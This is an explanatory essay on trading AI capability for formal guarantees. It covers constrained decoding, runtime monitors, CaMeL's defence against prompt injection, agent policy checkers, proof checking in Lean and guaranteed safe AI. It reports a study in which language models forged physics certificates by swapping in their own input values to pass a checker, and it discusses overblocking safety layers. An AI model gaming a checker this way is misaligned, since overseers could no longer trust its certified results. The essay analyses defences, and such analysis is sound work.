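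Grammar-constrained decoding prevents a language model from producing text that breaks a grammar, a set of rules that defines the permitted texts. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Before the computer picks one, a program sets the probability of every token the grammar forbids to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. This step is called masking.

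The guarantee covers only the output's format, so a refund of $5,000 for a $50 order can still be valid JSON. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats wrong answers in a valid format as the main worry for small models, because following the format may take up capacity they need to work out the answer.

#### Does the format harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models often reasoned worse when they had to use a fixed format. Its results for GPT-4o mini include two JSON settings. "JSON mode" was meant to produce valid JSON of any kind, while the newer "JSON schema" also guaranteed the right fields.

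| Task | Free text | JSON mode | JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The setting with the stronger guarantee did better than JSON mode on all three tasks, so the strength of the guarantee can't explain the losses. Tam and colleagues found one cause by reading the answers an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave on the last-letter task. In JSON mode, the model always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't improve the answer. On classification tasks, where the format limits the possible answers, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

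In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the comparison was unfair because the prompts differed. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran the three tasks with better prompts on a small open model, Llama 3 8B. Constrained output scored higher than unconstrained output on all three: 78% against 77% in mathematics, 77% against 73% on last letters and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects.

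Kurt works for .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding. The differences are also small, since a gap of four points on the 150 last-letter questions is only six answers. His more useful finding is that the same recorded free-text answers to the last-letter task scored 35%, 57% or 61%, depending on how the tester extracted the final answer.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, using JSON and three other formats.

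| Condition | Right answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | not required |
| Prompt asks for the format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Prompt asks for it, and masking enforces it | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The request caused most of the loss in accuracy. In a comparison that kept the prompt the same, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Masking blocks forbidden tokens but can't ensure that a model completes its output. Some masked outputs were still invalid, probably because they hit a length limit first.

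Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format if they could still extract the answer. A payment system would reject those outputs. If validity and correctness were unrelated, about 32% of outputs would be both valid and correct without masking, and about 51% with it. Masking would therefore be a large improvement for software that needs the format, even though it slightly lowers the score in the table.

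#### What masking can and cannot change

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning before the answer all stay the same, and the grammar allows the right answer. Suppose the model would write the right answer in the right form with probability 0.36. Along the way, the grammar removes 10% of the probability at one step and 20% at another. With masking, the probability rises to

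0.36 / (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.50.

Each division is by a number no greater than 1, so the result can't be lower than the original probability.

The theorem counts a right answer in the wrong format as an error, so part of the gain comes from the scoring rule. It also assumes that the grammar is correct. If the grammar accepts only positive whole numbers, the model can't solve a problem whose answer is −3.

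Masking can still lead to a bad choice among the permitted answers, because it checks only the next token. Suppose a field accepts only "New York" or "Boston". The model begins with "New" 80% of the time, but it nearly always continues with "Orleans" and continues with "York" only 1% of those times. It writes "Boston" the other 20% of the time. Without a mask, it is 25 times as likely to write "Boston" as "New York". The mask allows "New", since "New York" is on the list, and then forces "York", so the system answers "New York" 80% of the time.

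If Boston is right, its probability is still 20%, as the theorem implies. But a method that compared the complete permitted answers would choose Boston about 96% of the time. Lee and colleagues explain that this kind of exact sampling takes too much computation in general, though several methods approximate it. Both systems give the same guarantee, so the loss in this example comes from the method.

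The theorem also doesn't cover masks that change the reasoning itself. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when a mask restricted its output to the XML format. The model filled the answer field with remarks about solving the problem instead of solving it. With the same prompts and no mask, its accuracy fell by less than three points. With a JSON mask, it did slightly better than in free text, so the researchers suspect that its training had prepared it only for JSON.

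#### Reasoning first, format afterwards

A grammar that allows only the final answer can limit which problems a model can solve, however it is trained. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it normally handles long problems by writing down intermediate steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) considers whether a traveller can get from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to decide in a single step. The paper proves that no model with a fixed number of layers can then solve this problem for networks of every size, unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

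They also prove that a small change to the grammar removes the limit. The new grammar allows a stretch of reasoning and then requires a valid answer. The software that reads the answer still gets the same guarantee, and a suitable model can write out as many steps as the problem needs. In their experiments, alternating between free reasoning and constrained output raised accuracy by up to 10 points.

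Later methods use the same idea in different ways:

- Lee and colleagues let a model answer freely and then asked it to rewrite the answer in the required format. Compared with asking for the format at once, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened two. It roughly doubled the amount of text.
- *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses a free draft to guide the constrained answer. With a model of one billion parameters, the share of school mathematics answers that were both right and valid rose from 15% to 39%.
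- Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, switch the grammar on when the model produces a token that marks the end of its reasoning. They report accuracy gains of up to 27% over free text.

In their tests of masking, Nguyen and colleagues found that the third method added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. Making the grammar stricter where they knew more about the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters in the last-letter task, raised accuracy by up to 17.4% with the same prompt. Controlling the reasoning was riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but one model lost 6.6% on competition mathematics.

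Some recent commercial models hardly need these remedies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average with a JSON mask than in free text. For simple records like those in the tests, any inherent loss of accuracy is therefore probably close to zero. The loss may be larger for writing. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays and other texts in LaTeX, a typesetting format, the prose was worse even after they removed the markup, and rewriting a free-text draft in LaTeX recovered only part of the lost quality.

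### Keeping a way to stop

A physical system needs a different kind of rule, because whether an action is safe depends on what the system can do next. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design for this called Simplex. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a simpler backup based on the Boeing 747's.

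The monitor allows an action from the learned controller only if the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe, however bad the learned controller is. Similar reasoning applies to shields.

Suppose a car has 50 m of clear road ahead, and its simple controller does nothing but brake. With a deceleration of a, stopping from speed v takes v²/(2a) metres, so the highest safe speed is

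v = √(2a × 50).

Ignoring reaction time, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² can stop within 50 m from a speed of up to about 22 m/s (80 km/h). If the designers can assume only 3 m/s² because the road could be wet, the maximum speed is about 17 m/s (62 km/h).

| Assumed braking | Clear road | Delay before braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 50 m | none | 22.4 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 50 m | none | 17.3 m/s |
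| 5 m/s² | 50 m | 0.5 s | 20.0 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 100 m | none | 31.6 m/s |

The delay matters because a monitor checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every half second, and the learned controller's next action is to hold a speed of 21 m/s. By the next check, the car would have 39.5 m of clear road left but need 44.1 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the action and brakes. At 20 m/s, the car would have 40 m left and need exactly 40 m, so the monitor would allow the action.

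On a dry road, the cautious assumption lowers the speed limit from 22 to 17 m/s, so a 10 km trip takes 9.6 minutes instead of 7.5. A sensor that measures the road's grip could remove this delay without weakening the guarantee. The 22 m/s limit would remain, because it depends on the brakes and the view ahead. Drivers who exceed it save time but risk hitting something just beyond the clear stretch.

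Assuming stronger braking lets the car drive faster, but the guarantee fails if the assumption is wrong. If the monitor is set for braking at 5 m/s² and the road allows only 3, a car that brakes from 22.4 m/s will still be moving at 14 m/s (51 km/h) after 50 m. The guarantee also depends on the measured distance. In many cars that measurement comes from a learned vision system, and *Science of Safe AI* lists such components among those engineers find hard to verify. A monitor can therefore make up for a bad driving policy, but not for a detector that misses an obstacle.

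Handing over to an emergency controller is sometimes a stronger response than the situation needs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends control barrier functions, which change a command as little as possible to keep it safe. If the learned controller asks for too much acceleration, for example, the car accelerates more gently instead of braking hard. The set of safe states stays the same, but passengers lose less time and comfort.

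### Controlling the actions of software agents

Software agents are harder to control in this way. A car can nearly always brake, but an agent can't take back an email. Also, no equation predicts what will happen after an agent changes a file or writes to a customer. Bensalem and colleagues note that shields need a model of how actions lead to danger, which the environments of language-model agents don't provide. Designers of defences for these agents therefore often write rules about access to tools and data.

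Text from strangers is a particular problem for agents. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and may treat a sentence on the page as an instruction. Developers can train a model to resist this, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

#### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separate the two kinds of text. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay her plumber's latest invoice. Their system, CaMeL, would handle the request roughly as follows:

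1. A first language model sees the user's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, reads the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. A second language model, which has no access to tools, reads the invoice and returns the two values.
3. An ordinary program runs the steps. It records where each value came from and checks a policy before every action. The policy might, for instance, allow payments only to accounts that the user has approved.

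Text in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. The text also can't cause data to be sent anywhere the policy forbids. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the amount is right. The second model may misread the invoice, or the plumber may have charged too much.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging services, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee, while an undefended system solved 84% without one. The protection therefore lowered the score by seven percentage points, or about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended system could do. CaMeL also used more computing, because one model plans and another reads.

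The guarantee itself causes some of the loss in performance. If a user says "Do whatever my manager asks in her latest email", nobody can write the program before reading the email. A system that lets the email's contents determine its actions gives up the protection, though it could ask the user to approve each step. Other failures are easier to avoid, such as when the first model writes a faulty program because it can't see how a file is laid out. Better tool descriptions would help with that without weakening the guarantee.

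#### Other rules for agents

Later systems enforce other kinds of policy. VeriGuard writes a policy as code and verifies it before the agent starts work, leaving only a light check at run time. According to Bensalem and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of attacks to almost zero without substantially lowering the share of tasks completed. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of events, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order. It does this with a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once. It followed its rules perfectly in tests set in a shop and an airline.

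These results depend on someone first turning the policy into exact rules. ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents, had a recall of 90.1%, so it missed about one rule in ten. A monitor can't enforce the missing rules.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can be enough, because different facts become known at different times. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three residents before 15:00. Before the robot sets off, a first layer can check that its plan respects rest periods. A second layer, using sensors and current information, can find that one of the rooms is closed for a medical procedure. The third runs while the robot is moving and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor. A single program could make all these checks, but the researchers would say that it contains the three layers.

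The design gives a simple limit for the whole system. If the layers keep their promises with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all of them hold with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If each layer is 99% reliable, the robot is safe on at least 97% of its trips, even if the failures never coincide. That would be far too low for a care home. The researchers admit that even these probabilities are hard to estimate, because an agent's steps aren't independent trials.

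### Blocking too much

A safety certificate can't show that a system is useful, because a system that can't do its job may still satisfy the rules. For example, a car that never moves satisfies the braking rule, and an agent without tools never leaks a file. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a maximally cautious layer "could certifiably block all actions", and that their framework doesn't cover how well the system does its tasks.

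Even a layer that rarely interferes can stop a lot of work when tasks are long. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, about 18% of harmless tasks that take 20 actions will be blocked at least once. For tasks that take 100 actions, this rises to about 63%. An agent that can find another way or ask its user for approval will still finish some of these tasks, but a person who has to approve every blocked action may soon start approving them without looking.

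Guarantees do not always require blocking most actions, so the objection is not decisive. CaMeL, for example, kept more than nine-tenths of the undefended system's score. As in CaMeL's test, a buyer should ask what share of ordinary tasks the system solves with and without the protection. Some systems can also be guaranteed to act eventually. An engineer could prove, for example, that a lift never moves with its doors open and that it answers every call within five minutes. A lift that did nothing would meet the first requirement but violate the second.

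### Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send email but can't see the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but the first can pass a record to the second, which can email it to anyone.

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that checking each component separately can't guarantee that the combination is safe. The smallest case has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f, and a rule that anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but together they can obtain f. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

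To see how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 records from two public benchmarks in which AI systems used several tools. In 42.6% of them, some step needed two or more capabilities at once. Most of these joint requirements are presumably harmless, like needing both a flight price and a visa check to book a trip, so the figure doesn't measure how often safe agents combine into a dangerous system.

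The theorem doesn't rule out guarantees for combined systems. If the developers have a complete list of capabilities and the rules that connect them, a program can repeatedly add whatever the agents could obtain until nothing new appears, then check the result for anything forbidden. This takes time proportional to the size of the list. Deciding whether a given set of capabilities is a smallest possible dangerous combination is much harder in general, but developers can do that once, before the system runs. The larger difficulty is making the list complete, because every check will miss a capability that nobody wrote down.

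How much useful work the company loses by preventing the leak depends on how precise its rule is. It could prevent the leak by forbidding the two agents to work together, but then they couldn't email a customer a copy of her own record. A rule about the flow of data, like those in CaMeL, could prevent the leak and still allow that email by letting a record go only to the customer it describes. The system would then have to track where every piece of data came from and know which address belongs to which customer.

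## Can outputs be guaranteed by checking them afterwards?

Shields, grammars and data-flow rules restrict a model while it works. Developers can instead leave the model unrestricted and have a separate program accept or reject the finished result. If that program never accepts a wrong answer, the model's mistakes waste computing time but never reach the user, however erratic the model is. This arrangement is the best case against a general trade-off, because the checker provides the guarantee while the system still benefits from the model's peak performance.

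### Free attempts and a strict check

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A system that tries up to k times, and stops as soon as the checker accepts an answer, delivers one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is pass@k, and the checker lets the user benefit from all of it. For a model that is right only 5% of the time, the results are as follows:

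| Attempts allowed | Tasks answered | Tasks declined | Average attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 8.0 |
| 60 | 95% | 5% | 19.1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 19.9 |

If a checker rejects every wrong answer, a model that is wrong 19 times out of 20 can, with up to 60 attempts per task, answer 95% of tasks and never answer wrongly. The guarantee itself takes nothing useful away, because it rules out only wrong answers, which were worth nothing to the user. However, the system needs more computing time, about 19 attempts per task instead of one, and it declines 5% of tasks. These drawbacks are unacceptable where an answer has to come at once, as when a car must steer around a cyclist and can't wait for 60 attempts or decline to act.

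If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the approximation behind the rule of three gives about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 60 attempts when p is 0.05, but 30,000 when p is 0.0001. The 2024 tests of o1-preview on Blocksworld puzzles are an early example of the difference. A short program can check a plan for stacking blocks by simulating the moves, so a developer could easily have blocked every wrong plan the model produced. But on the largest puzzles, where o1-preview did worst, it would have needed a great many attempts to find a correct plan, while the planner Fast Downward could solve them directly.

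Real checkers make mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects half of the right answers, p falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and 60 attempts succeed on 78% of tasks instead of 95%. Doubling the number of attempts makes up for this, but extra attempts don't help if the checker accepts wrong answers. If it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, about 16% of the answers that users receive are wrong. That share is much higher when right answers are rarer, as in the chemist's laboratory screen.

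### What a proof assistant establishes

Mathematicians have checkers that almost never accept a wrong proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a strict formal language. The user writes the definitions, the statement and the steps, and a small core program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or a language model found the steps. A user can mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add an extra axiom, so anyone who relies on a proof should also confirm that it contains neither.

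When Lean accepts such a proof, the statement as written in Lean follows from the axioms, apart from a small risk of a bug in the kernel. The statement may still not mean what its author intended. The Goldbach conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" to include all odd numbers, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because any even n equals 1 + (n − 1) and both of those numbers are odd. Lean's own conventions can also mislead, such as defining 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers.

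A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original gives 1. When the researchers asked the model to turn this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The formal proof was valid, but the written proof still had the wrong factors.

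They found a similar mismatch in a much more prominent case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Its model had produced a paper and a Lean proof that some solutions break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest estimate in the Lean proof needs m + 5, so it is weaker. A second estimate, about pressure, has a different bound and a different argument in the Lean proof.

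Bastounis and colleagues say only that the Lean proof doesn't confirm the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean proof, if people have examined the formal statement, but a mathematician who wants to learn the paper's methods still needs reviewers to read it.

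Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. Like other undecidability results, this one applies to methods that must work for every possible text, so an author can still write a short, unambiguous statement.

### Formal mathematics in 2026

At the beginning of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Finding all ten solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000, according to a statement from the company quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model searched for the solutions without any formal restriction. People then prepared the manuscripts with its help, and it wrote a Lean proof of each result, so guaranteeing the results did not limit the search.

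The extra work was moderate for the Navier–Stokes problem as well. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. The guarantee therefore added about a fifth to the time, not counting the effort people have since spent comparing the two versions.

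On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection, 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, and that most results took about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some of those without one could contain errors.

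By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, or one for every 26 problems that OpenAI posed. This low rate would be a more serious problem if nobody could tell the 156 from the rest.

The warning about errors proved justified one day after the release, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Lean would have rejected a faithful version of the argument with that error in it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI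 should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. OpenAI instead chose to publish more results with weaker guarantees. Townsend's approach would have held back more than half of the main results, at least until the model had formalised them.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that still have no Lean proof, which only specialists can settle. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant. Lean had verified one of those seven.

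Checking by hand limits how much of a model's peak performance people can use. First Proof, a public challenge, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions are ordinary written proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In the second round, at least one AI solved six or seven of the ten problems essentially correctly. But Scientific American reports that the models also produced so much worthless text that finding the good proofs took "heroic interventions".

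### Programs with proofs

The same method works for software. A person writes a specification, a model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it, and a checker accepts or rejects the pair. The program is ordinary code, which is usually much easier to verify than the neural network that wrote it.

Engineers have proved important programs correct by hand, including seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, how an American defence programme put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew, and had experts attack them for a long time. The components withstood the attacks, but few companies have tried proving programs correct because the effort has tended to grow very quickly with a program's size.

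AI systems could do much of that work. They have also made it more urgent, because they write code faster than people can review it. Ammann gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which reproduced a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics programs, a task that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

A specification can easily leave something out. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The author has to add that the output must contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Even then, the program might take a year to sort a long list unless the specification also limits the running time.

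A model that makes many attempts is good at finding such gaps. Suppose that 5% of its programs do what the user wanted, and another 10% satisfy the specification but are useless to her. The checker accepts both kinds, so two-thirds of the programs she receives are useless, though each comes with a valid proof. More attempts would not change that proportion. She has to fix the specification, which she may do only after someone notices the problem.

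A specification is often much shorter than the program, so people have less to review. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions behind them as AI systems take over the proofs. The programme she directs is therefore also developing tools that search for surprising cases and hidden assumptions, so people can see what a specification permits.

### Certificates that a model can forge

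A checker can also fail because the model controls what it checks. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, Vyas and Stoev (2026) tested a system in which a language model proposes a design and a physics program either certifies it or reports which law it violates. The model can then revise the design or conclude that the goal is impossible. They wrote 50 feasible goals and 25 impossible ones in five fields, including drones, DNA and electrical filters.

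Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a valid design for 26 of the feasible goals without the physics program and for 44 with it. Part of this gain comes from the feedback and further attempts, not from the checking itself. In the six failures, the system didn't certify anything false. Two runs timed out, three stalled without a verdict, and in one the model wrongly classified the goal as impossible.

The impossible goals exposed a weakness in the first version of the checker. One goal asked the model to verify that two orbiting bodies with masses of 36 and 29 suns had a chirp mass, a quantity that physicists calculate from the two masses, of 50 suns. The correct value is 28.1. Because the model submitted both the masses and the claimed result in this version, it could replace the given pair with, for example, two bodies of 57.4 suns each, whose chirp mass is 50. The physics program would find the formula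 correct and certify the wrong pair. In 15 trials on three goals of this type, the model obtained a false certificate 10 times.

Vyas and Stoev fixed this by having the physics program read the masses from the goal and calculate the chirp mass itself, so the model could no longer change either. They then found no false certificates in 80 trials. By the rule of three, 80 trials alone would support only a rate below 3.75%. The guarantee is much stronger because the checker's design gives the model no way to submit a false value. The trials tested whether the software followed that design.

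| Model | Valid designs alone | Valid designs with the physics program | False certificates, model supplies values | False certificates, program derives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | not tested | 0 of 25 | not tested |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, never reached a verdict on any of the 25 impossible goals, so it obtained no false certificates. The researchers tested it only with the weaker checker, so this result isn't evidence about the better one. Of the two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B completed fewer designs than Gemini with the better checker, but neither obtained a false certificate. Using the less capable model reduced the system's coverage without weakening its guarantee.

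A simple program without a language model solved all 14 filter and chirp-mass problems that the researchers tried it on, much as Fast Downward did in Blocksworld. In such fields, the language model mainly lets people state their goals in ordinary words. A certificate also covers only the equations in the physics program. A drug particle that satisfies the standard theory of particle clumping may still clump in the laboratory, because the theory leaves out some forces.

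### Tasks without a checker

For most tasks people give AI systems, nobody has a program that can recognise a good result. A company that asks for a business plan will learn only years later whether the plan was good, and even then it won't know how a different plan would have done.

Other tasks have a checker for only part of the requirement. A program can easily confirm that a delivery route visits all 200 customers and is shorter than 300 km. Confirming that no shorter route exists can take enormously more work, so a company that insists on the shortest route may have to do without a guarantee.

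Sometimes the model can supply evidence that makes its answer easier to check. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it must eventually come to rest, and we can know this without following every path it might take. To prove that a machine will settle into a safe state, engineers look for a quantity that keeps falling as the ball's energy does, called a Lyapunov function. These functions can be very hard to find but are much easier to check. Ammann wants AI systems to search for them, for example for a neural network that controls a power grid, and a small, trusted program to check them. This could let us verify some systems that nobody could verify directly.

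When a system acts in the world, a checker has to judge an action before anyone can see its effects, so it needs some way to predict them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a world model to predict the effects of an AI system's outputs. In their framework, guaranteed safe AI, a verifier checks the predicted effects against a safety specification. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Where neither is possible, an estimate of that limit can be enough if it approaches the true limit as computing power increases.

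Suppose an AI system sets the doses of an insulin pump. The world model is a set of equations for how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar, with a range of values for whatever differs between patients. The specification requires that blood sugar never fall below a set minimum. The verifier allows a dose only if blood sugar would stay at or above that minimum for every value in the range. The system may use any method to choose the dose, however opaque, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the method.

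The range determines how much performance is lost to the guarantee. Suppose the patient's blood sugar is 6 units above the lowest acceptable level, and one dose lowers it by 2 to 4 units. The verifier can then allow at most 1.5 doses. If each dose actually lowers it by only 2, his blood sugar falls by 3 units when it could safely have fallen by 6. As with the skier's forecasts, better information reduces this loss without weakening the guarantee. If measurements narrowed the range to between 2 and 2.4, the verifier could allow 2.5 doses, and his blood sugar would fall by 5 units.

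Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. They point out that OpenAI and outside experts examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, fewer than 0.4% failed per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers had an easier task because they can calculate the load on a beam, while no formula gives the effect of a conversation.

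#### Can anyone trust the world model?

The most serious objection is that a proof about a model of the world applies to the world only if the model is accurate. If the patient takes a medicine that the equations leave out, the pump may harm him even though every step of the proof is valid. Nobody can prove that a model includes everything important, because only observation can support that claim. The framework therefore still needs the kind of evidence it was meant to improve on, but about the model of the patient rather than the AI system.

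Defenders can reply that this is true of every engineered product, including the aircraft and medical devices that people already trust. The world model can also be approximate. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that it cover every effect relevant to the specification, err on the side of caution where feasible, and represent uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. Ammann adds monitoring during use, which raises an alarm when events differ from the model's predictions. A backup controller could then take over, as in Simplex.

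These replies are convincing for an insulin pump, which affects one patient through one substance, but much less so for a general assistant. An assistant's answers affect the world through what millions of readers do with them, and a cautious model that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out nearly every answer. The framework could still cover specific actions by the assistant, such as payments or changes to a database.

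The specification raises a similar difficulty, because harm and causation are hard to define in general. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using definitions for particular settings, such as a minimum blood sugar level, or combining several specifications. They also want society to deliberate about which risks are acceptable. Before a verifier could check a requirement such as "never manipulate anyone", people would have to agree on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

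### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice that the framework's supporters have described. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, led it before Ammann did. It began in mid-2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

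ARIA has since changed both the method and the aim. It had set aside £18 million to train AI models for the necessary formal work. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected general models to acquire many of the required abilities anyway. The agency moved the money to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. This decision supports the case against the trade-off, since it is based on the assumption that ordinary AI development will provide the abilities needed for guarantees.

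The change of aim is less encouraging. Ammann writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware correct. They range from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

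Software is a sensible place to start because a program's behaviour is easier to model than a patient's or a city's. Later projects may deal with energy grids, transport and medical devices. The programme ends in late 2027, and its results should show more clearly how much work a proof still requires when AI systems do most of it. A proof that a phone's code is secure would not show that an AI system which writes code, gives advice and runs errands is safe in everything it does.
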